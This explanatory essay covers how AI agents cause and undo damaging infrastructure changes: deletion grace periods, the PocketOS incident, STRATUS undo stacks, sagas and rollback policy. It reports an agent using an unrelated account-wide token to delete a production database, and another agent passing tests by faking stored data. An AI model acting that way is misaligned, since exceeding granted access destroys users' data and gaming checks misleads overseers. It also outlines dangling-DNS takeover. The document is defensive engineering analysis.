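When an agent deletes a resource, someone else may be able to claim its name. Suppose the shop runs a summer sale at `sale.shop.example`, and DNS, the internet's directory of names, points that name to a storage bucket containing the sale pages. In September the agent deletes the bucket to save money but leaves the DNS record in place. With many storage services, another customer could then create a bucket with the same name, and visitors to `sale.shop.example` would see that customer's pages. A fraudster could put up a fake checkout there and probably get a valid security certificate for it, because certificate issuers often check only whether the applicant controls what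 the address displays.

The same can happen with a public IP address, which normally goes back to the provider's pool when a customer releases it. An attacker can't usually pick a particular address, but can keep requesting new ones until they get a useful one. An expired domain is worse, because its next owner can also receive the old owner's email, including password reset links.

Applying last month's Terraform code won't recover a bucket name that another customer now holds. The shop still controls its DNS, so it can stop the fraud by deleting the record. The safe order is to delete the record, wait for cached copies to expire, and only then release the bucket or address. Terraform handles the first step if both are in the same project and the record refers to the bucket, because it deletes dependent resources first. Many companies manage DNS separately, in which case the agent has to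 check for records itself.

Deletion rules vary widely between services. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deleting a storage volume can't be undone. AWS's separate service for payment keys has a waiting period of 3 to 180 days before deletion, and Huawei Cloud's *Why Cannot I Delete a CMK Immediately?* gives a range of 7 to 1,096 days for its encryption keys.

| What is deleted | Waiting period | Who can shorten it | How to cancel | Can someone else claim it? |
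|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS encryption key | 7 to 30 days | Anyone who can cancel and reschedule the deletion | In KMS, then enable the key | No |
| Railway volume | 48 hours | Nobody, according to Railway | Link emailed to administrators | No |
| Akamai volume | None | – | Impossible | No |
| Storage bucket name | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Create the bucket again, if the name is free | Often |
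| Public IP address | Usually none | – | Ask for it back, if it is free | Yes |
| Expired domain | Depends on the domain's ending | Depends on the registrar | Renew it | Yes |

Azure and Google Cloud also keep deleted encryption keys recoverable for a limited period. On Azure, someone with the right permission can permanently delete a key before that period ends, unless the team has turned on purge protection.

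A waiting period can also cause errors. AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords, reserves a deleted secret's name until the wait is over, so an agent that deletes a secret and tries to create it again gets an error. The agent could free the name by using the delete command's option to skip the wait, but it should cancel the deletion and update the existing secret instead.

### The PocketOS deletion

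In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. The agent used an interface that had no waiting period, although the same provider's dashboard had one. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

On 24 April the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. According to Crane in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found a Railway API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, intending to fix the mismatch. The volume held the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

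When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science cautions that such confessions are generated text and don't show understanding, but the explanation is at least consistent with what the agent did. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own description of the incident, the token covered Crane's whole account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project and environment, and one limited to staging should have made the request fail. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

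Crane published his account the next day. He wrote that the volume's backups had been deleted with it and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site. His team began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the Sunday and had the data back 30 minutes later. Both men gave that figure, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

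Some later accounts still describe the data as lost. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote on 4 May that PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old backup. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, lists "significant data loss". Both seem to follow Crane's first post. He later confirmed the recovery, and Railway says he got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says only that the data was restored "apparently in full".

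Crane's and Railway's accounts of the backups are compatible. Railway says the call deleted the backups' records along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable to Crane. But the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for its own use, whether or not a customer has set up any. Customers can't restore these themselves, and Crane had waited more than a day for an answer. A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the delay came from a support engineer who thought someone else was handling the request.

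Railway's staff knew that the interface deleted volumes immediately, though Cooper's term for it, "legacy endpoint", makes this sound like an oversight. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer used the same call and deleted the wrong one of two volumes. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asks whether Railway has any snapshot of the data. An employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. The employee quotes a warning that also appears in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, but doesn't mention the disaster backups, so it isn't clear whether Railway could have recovered that customer's data too.

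### How Railway delays a deletion

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, had already explained how the dashboard's version worked:

1. The server checks that the user has access. For a destructive change, the user must be an administrator and, if two-factor login is set up, complete it.
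2. The system marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the 48 hours to end.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
5. Otherwise, it detaches the volume from the services that use it, destroys the data on the host machine and updates its records.

If an error interrupts the process, the system clears the deletion time and reports the failure. This is a good default because a fault during the wait leaves the customer with an unwanted volume instead of a missing one. But at an earlier step, the published code deletes the volume immediately if a request doesn't specify a delay, or doesn't include the user or the ID of the change. Rejecting an incomplete request would be safer. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the agent's request triggered this immediate deletion.

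If the delay had applied, Crane would probably have got his database back without Railway's help. The production system failed at once and he was investigating within the first 30 hours, so the emailed link would still have worked. A 48-hour wait is much less useful for a volume that nobody reads every day. If an agent deletes last year's accounts at six on a Friday evening, the wait ends at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

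### Deleted volumes that still appear

The delay has also caused some confusion. In August 2026, a customer, meirelon, deleted a volume and saw a message saying it was deleted, but the volume was still in the list. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes trying again through the command line, the API and the dashboard before learning that the first attempt had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. The customer suggested changing the message to "queued for deletion".

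An agent could easily make the same mistake and try more drastic methods. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) lists six attempts to remove an old volume, including attaching it to a temporary service and deleting the service. The old volume was called `postgres-volume-R-MM`, and the customer's live database was in the same project on a volume called `postgres-volume`. An agent that shortened the name on its sixth attempt would have scheduled the live database for deletion.

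The opposite mistake is to think a volume is safe when its deletion is still pending. *Cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume* (egartei5) describes a customer who accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and reattached the old volume. The website came back online, but Railway was still due to destroy the volume on 12 August, and only the link in the administrators' email could cancel that. An agent that only checked whether the site worked would have reported a successful recovery, and the database would have disappeared within two days. After any recovery, an agent should check the volume's deletion date as well as test the site.

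Waiting periods can also block deployments. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer on Railway's free plan who couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the account's storage limit. Railway has told customers that neither they nor its staff can shorten the wait. That frustrates customers who want the volume gone, but it also means an agent can't persuade anyone to skip the wait.

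## Agents that undo their own changes

A waiting period helps only if a person notices the mistake in time. An agent could also check the results of its own commands and reverse the ones that made things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this while repairing faults on Kubernetes. It has four agents, one each to detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change anything, and ordinary program code decides which agent runs next.

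### How STRATUS decides whether to keep a change

STRATUS rates the condition of the system with a severity score:

*μ* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

*A* is the number of active alerts. *V* is the number of broken service-level agreements, which are promises such as "99.9 percent of requests succeed". *L* is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights are positive. With weights of 1, 5 and 3 for *A*, *V* and *L*, a system with four alerts, one broken agreement and two unhealthy machines scores 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

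Each attempted repair is a transaction, a group of commands that STRATUS keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. The repair agent records the current state, called a checkpoint, and its score.
2. It runs at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates the score again. If the score is the same or lower, it keeps the changes.
4. If the score is higher or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the checkpoint.

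The undo agent works from a stack, a list that it reads from the newest entry to the oldest. Each entry holds a command and the earlier state of the object that the command changed. Suppose an agent raises the shop's connection limit from 100 to 200 and then to 300. The older entry holds 100 and the newer one holds 200. The undo agent sets the limit to 200 and then to 100, its original value. If it started with the oldest entry, it would leave the limit at 200.

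In one of the paper's examples, an agent attempts a repair by scaling a service to zero, changing its image and scaling back up to three Pods, but the new image is faulty. The severity score rises from 15 to 24 and ends at 30. Because the final score is higher than the initial one, the undo agent restores the old state, and the score returns to 15. When the same three steps install a good image, the score rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, and the agent keeps the change.

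### The proof and its assumptions

Chen and colleagues prove that, outside a transaction, the score never exceeds its starting value *b*. They call this property transactional no-regression and make three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- An undo restores the checkpoint exactly.
- No transaction has more than 20 commands.

The proof is by induction. The score starts at *b*. Suppose that at some later point the score is no higher than *b*. If an agent only reads, the score stays the same. If a transaction succeeds, the new score is no higher than the old one. If it fails, exact undo restores the old score. The next score is therefore also no higher than *b*.

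The argument assumes that only the agents change the system. A failing system often gets worse on its own, as when a disk keeps filling, so the real score can pass *b* while the agents are only reading logs. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. The scores during that time, which the paper calls "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents. If an agent scaled the shop's checkout to zero for three minutes, the shop would miss 360 orders, even if the undo then restored every Pod.

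The induction doesn't need the third assumption. The assumption limits how long the system goes without protection, but not the damage, since a single command can delete a database. Chen and colleagues chose a limit of 20 steps by testing how many steps agents needed to solve problems, and success levelled off after about 15.

To make exact undo realistic, STRATUS rejects commands that can't be undone or converts them into ones that can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks namespace deletion and does dry runs of commands where Kubernetes supports them. The researchers concede that perfect undo is still hard in practice for application data and external systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

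### What undo added in the experiments

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, and then removed the undo and the retries.

| Setup | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

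Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to failed repairs damaging the system further, which leaves the next attempt with a harder problem. That explanation is plausible, and it gives a team a reason to want undo even if it doesn't care about the formal guarantee.

The evidence is thin, though. The gap between the first two rows is six problems, and the model dates from August 2024. The reported result uses the best of five settings for the randomness of the model's output, all tried on the same 13 problems. At the other four settings, the full system solved between 33 and 56 percent.

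On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo. In eight problems, the fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected Pods, because the program injecting the fault didn't recognise the new ones. Chen and colleagues point out that a restart would not fix a wrong setting in a real system.

### Newer tests of operations agents

Several of the same researchers later helped build a larger benchmark. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each of 90 problems and hid the fault injector from them. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5 percent of the faults, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, repaired 75.6 percent. Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for STRATUS's lead, but the lead is only about eight runs out of 270, and the two agents differ in many other ways.

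The order changed when the researchers added noise, meaning brief disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a Pod that crashes and recovers. STRATUS fell to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3 percent. After a wrong diagnosis, STRATUS made an average of 3.8 repair attempts without noise but only 1.6 with it. One possible reason is that disturbances ended during repair attempts, which made useless repairs look successful. A severity score doesn't distinguish a successful repair from a disturbance that ended on its own. An agent that relies on the score can also undo a good repair because an unrelated Pod crashed around the same time.

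A system can also look healthy while the work is unfinished. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9 percent of the checks on whether the repair would last (through a restart, for instance), and 38.9 percent of the checks on cleanup. An undo stack might help with cleanup because it already lists what the agent created.

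*SRE-Marathon* (2026) scores an agent's conduct as well as its repairs. Its risk score is the number of actions outside the scope of the incident plus attempts at forbidden actions, divided by all executed actions plus the forbidden attempts. An agent that executed 18 commands, one of them out of scope, and attempted two forbidden ones would have a risk score of 3/20, or 15 percent. Under STRATUS's commit rule, the out-of-scope command would matter only if it raised the severity score.

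### Undoing the shop's whole change

STRATUS repairs faults rather than releasing features, but its rule is easy to apply to the shop. The undo stack lists the agent's four changes in reverse order.

| Step | Agent's change | Undo | What the undo doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rotated the encryption key | None needed, since the old invoices stay readable | The old key material as the one in use |
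| 2 | Raised the connection limit to 300 | Set it to 100 and restart the database | Requests that fail during the restart; a colleague's later increase |
| 3 | Renamed `address` | Rename it back | Orders that fail until version 1 is running |
| 4 | Shipped version 2 | Start version 1's containers | Charges, emails and orders from requests already served |

Exact undo fails in every row. The failure in the first row is harmless, but a strict rule would still forbid the rotation unless the provider offered a call to reverse it. In the second row, the assumption of a single writer also fails, because STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from writing at the same time but doesn't stop the colleague who added 50 connections.

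Steps 3 and 4 show a problem with undoing changes in reverse order. The worst time to undo the rename is first, because about 80 orders fail, compared with about 20 if the agent undid it halfway through the rollout. Reverse order returns the system to each state it passed through during the original change, so it is safe only if all those states worked. With expand and contract, they all would have worked, and the agent could stop the undo at any point without breaking the checkout.

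The larger problem is that STRATUS's rule would never start this undo. Before the change, the shop has no alerts, broken agreements or unhealthy machines, so its severity is 0. It stays at 0 after the change because the double delivery charge causes no errors. The agent therefore keeps the change, and the shop overcharges its customers without violating the guarantee.

An alert for orders with two delivery charges would fix this case, as long as it fires before the agent compares the scores. If the alert takes five minutes to fire, the agent has to wait that long before committing, and no other agent can make changes during that time.

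### Deletions that nobody has noticed

An agent might delete last year's invoices to free some space, using a command that the safety rules don't recognise as destructive. If no customer opens an old invoice that afternoon, severity stays the same and the agent keeps the deletion. Dropping a column that only a monthly report uses would pass in the same way, as would scheduling the destruction of a rarely used key. Some deletions even improve the score, because removing a broken service together with its alerts lowers *A*.

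Committing a change can also delete the data needed to undo it. *CoAgent* saves a copy of this data but discards it when the agent's session commits, on the grounds that nobody will need an undo after that. If nobody notices a deletion until after the commit, the copy is already gone. Keeping it for 30 days after the commit would take some storage, but it would give people time to notice the deletion and undo it.

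More checks, such as comparing row counts and file counts before and after, would catch more problems but not all of them, because someone has to think of each check. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe asking an agent to speed up a program for storing data. Nobody had written down that the program must store what its users give it. The agent made the program six times as fast and passed every test by having it regenerate the test's predictable values on request instead of storing anything.

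### Sagas and compensation

An undo stack can't reverse payments and emails, because they leave the system as soon as the agent sends them. In 1987 database researchers proposed the saga for long tasks with steps like these. A saga splits the task into small transactions and pairs each with a compensating action. For one order, a shop might reserve the stock, charge the card and book a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the card and then releases the stock.

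To use sagas, an agent needs to know which tool compensates for which. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) divides this problem into finding the compensating operation for each tool and finding the inputs that operation needs. For example, a refund needs the payment's ID, so the agent has to save that ID when it takes the payment.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) stresses that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions. This conflicts with the advice to deny agents permission to delete, because an agent undoes a creation by deleting what it created. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission for its compensation. Applied loosely, this would let an agent with permission to create databases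 delete them too. The shop should instead give the undo its own role, which can delete only the resources that the same task created.

A lost reply causes another kind of failure. If the shop's agent sends a refund and the connection drops, it can't tell whether the customer got the money. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 workflows with two small open-weight models. The agents completed 83.5 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a command succeeded but the reply was lost, they recovered 46.7 percent of the time, counting only tasks they could complete normally. Agents that simply retried the command repeated its effect in 53.3 percent of trials.

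A log kept by the agent barely helped, with 51.7 percent, because it recorded what the agent had sent but not what the other system had done. An undo stack has the same weakness. An idempotency key is a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request. In the three workflows where the server supported these keys, agents recovered every time without duplicates. Larger commercial models also did worse at recovering than at the original tasks, so the shop should attach a key to each of its 60 refunds whichever model sends them.

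### Holding effects back until they are safe

Delaying an outside effect is often better than compensating for it. When an agent books a trip, *Atomix* (2026) holds the confirmation email, which nobody can recall, until the rest of the booking is safe to settle. *Cordon* (2026) likewise distinguishes local changes, which it can roll back, from messages and network requests, which it can only delay, audit or compensate for. CoAgent refuses an unrecoverable call until every agent ahead of the caller has committed, then notifies the caller that it may proceed.

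Mraz and colleagues explain how this applies to everything an agent touches, distinguishing three kinds of state. The orchestrator in the table is the program that assigns tasks to agents.

| State | Example | Can it be reverted? | Can it be recreated after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Its conversation and temporary files | Yes, from a snapshot | Files yes, reasoning no |
| The orchestrator's | The plan and the status of each task | Yes | Yes, from its log |
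| External | Databases, cloud resources, payments | Only if staged; otherwise someone must compensate | Only if repeating the action is safe |

A staged write stays tentative until the agent confirms it. Card payments can already work this way, since a shop can reserve the money at checkout and collect it later. If the shop collected the money an hour after each order, it could correct all 60 double charges before any money moved.

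Mraz and colleagues would give each task an identifier and pass it to every system the task touches. To cancel the task, the orchestrator would find all the writes with that identifier and revert or compensate for each one. It would also cancel tasks that had relied on those writes and leave other tasks alone, which would protect the colleague's 50 connections better than a checkpoint does. The hard part is making different systems return to the same logical point. If the shop's database went back to noon but its file store stayed at one o'clock, an hour of invoices would belong to orders that no longer existed.

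This proposal is for systems that mostly don't exist yet. Databases and payment companies would have to accept the identifiers, and few agent systems have even basic rollback. *Always-On Agents* found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

### Deciding who may roll back, and to which version

An agent that undoes its own changes can restore a dangerous old state. If the shop replaced last month's version because of a security hole, an automatic undo could bring the hole back. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for applications that run in protected memory on a cloud that is not fully trusted.

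Earlier security systems for such applications combined a fingerprint of the stored data with a hardware counter that only goes up, and signed the result. When the application read its data, it checked that the counter matched. This prevented attackers from passing off old files as current, but it also prevented administrators from restoring them.

Burke and colleagues' system, REBOUND, treats a rollback as a new forward step. An independent program checks that the old version is genuine, that policy allows the rollback, and that nobody has withdrawn the version. REBOUND then restores the application, settings and data together or not at all, and records who requested the rollback and why in a log that reveals tampering. In tests with GitLab's deployment pipelines, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5 percent to long ones.

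REBOUND wasn't designed for agents, but its checks would suit them. The shop could let its agent return to any version from the past month except the withdrawn ones, and require an engineer's approval for any rollback that includes the database. Approval doesn't make a rollback more exact, so restoring yesterday's data would still lose today's orders.

### Replaying what users did

The best answer to that loss comes from *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003), which presents an email service that let administrators undo their own mistakes. The service logged each user's actions before they reached the system. To undo a mistake, it returned its stored data to an earlier point, and the administrator made the repair. The service then replayed the logged actions on the repaired system and compensated for any differences that users could see.

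STRATUS cites this work as the source of its system-wide undo, but it has no replay step. For the shop, replay would mean returning to the data from before the release, correcting the delivery charge and running the 600 orders again, with a stand-in for the payment company so that customers aren't charged again. The new totals would differ from what customers had paid in 60 of the orders, and those are the orders to refund. Replay would also recover the 43,200 orders missing from a six-hour-old backup, if the log survived.

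Logging added little overhead to the email service, and one disk could hold days or weeks of logs. But email is an easy case, because most people will accept a message that arrives late or comes with an explanation. If a shop replays its orders and a different customer gets the last pair of shoes, a person, or at least a policy, has to decide who keeps them.

### Refusing whatever has no undo

STRATUS's strictest rule forbids any action that cannot be undone. A program can enforce this without judging the agent's reasons, and the rule encourages tool builders to make more actions reversible, as STRATUS does by moving files to a backup volume. The rule seems right for deletions of original data.

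Applying the rule against irreversible changes to everything would stop the shop from doing business. The agent could not send a refund, email customers it had overcharged, or permanently erase someone's data when the law requires it. It could not even enlarge a disk, because AWS disks can't be shrunk afterwards. If the database's disk were about to fill up and stop all orders, waiting 15 minutes for an engineer would cost $36,000 at $20 per lost order. Enlarging the disk unnecessarily might cost $12 a month.

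Reversible actions can still be very expensive. Scaling the checkout to zero is easy to undo, but the shop loses $2,400 a minute until someone does. An agent's permissions should therefore depend on whether an action can be undone and how much the shop could lose before and after the undo.

The shop could still have the agent refuse actions it can't undo by default, but let engineers write exceptions in advance, each with a limit. The agent might be allowed to double a disk's size once a day, or to refund up to $20 per order with an idempotency key. It could prepare any other action it can't undo, such as an email to every customer, and wait for an engineer to release it.
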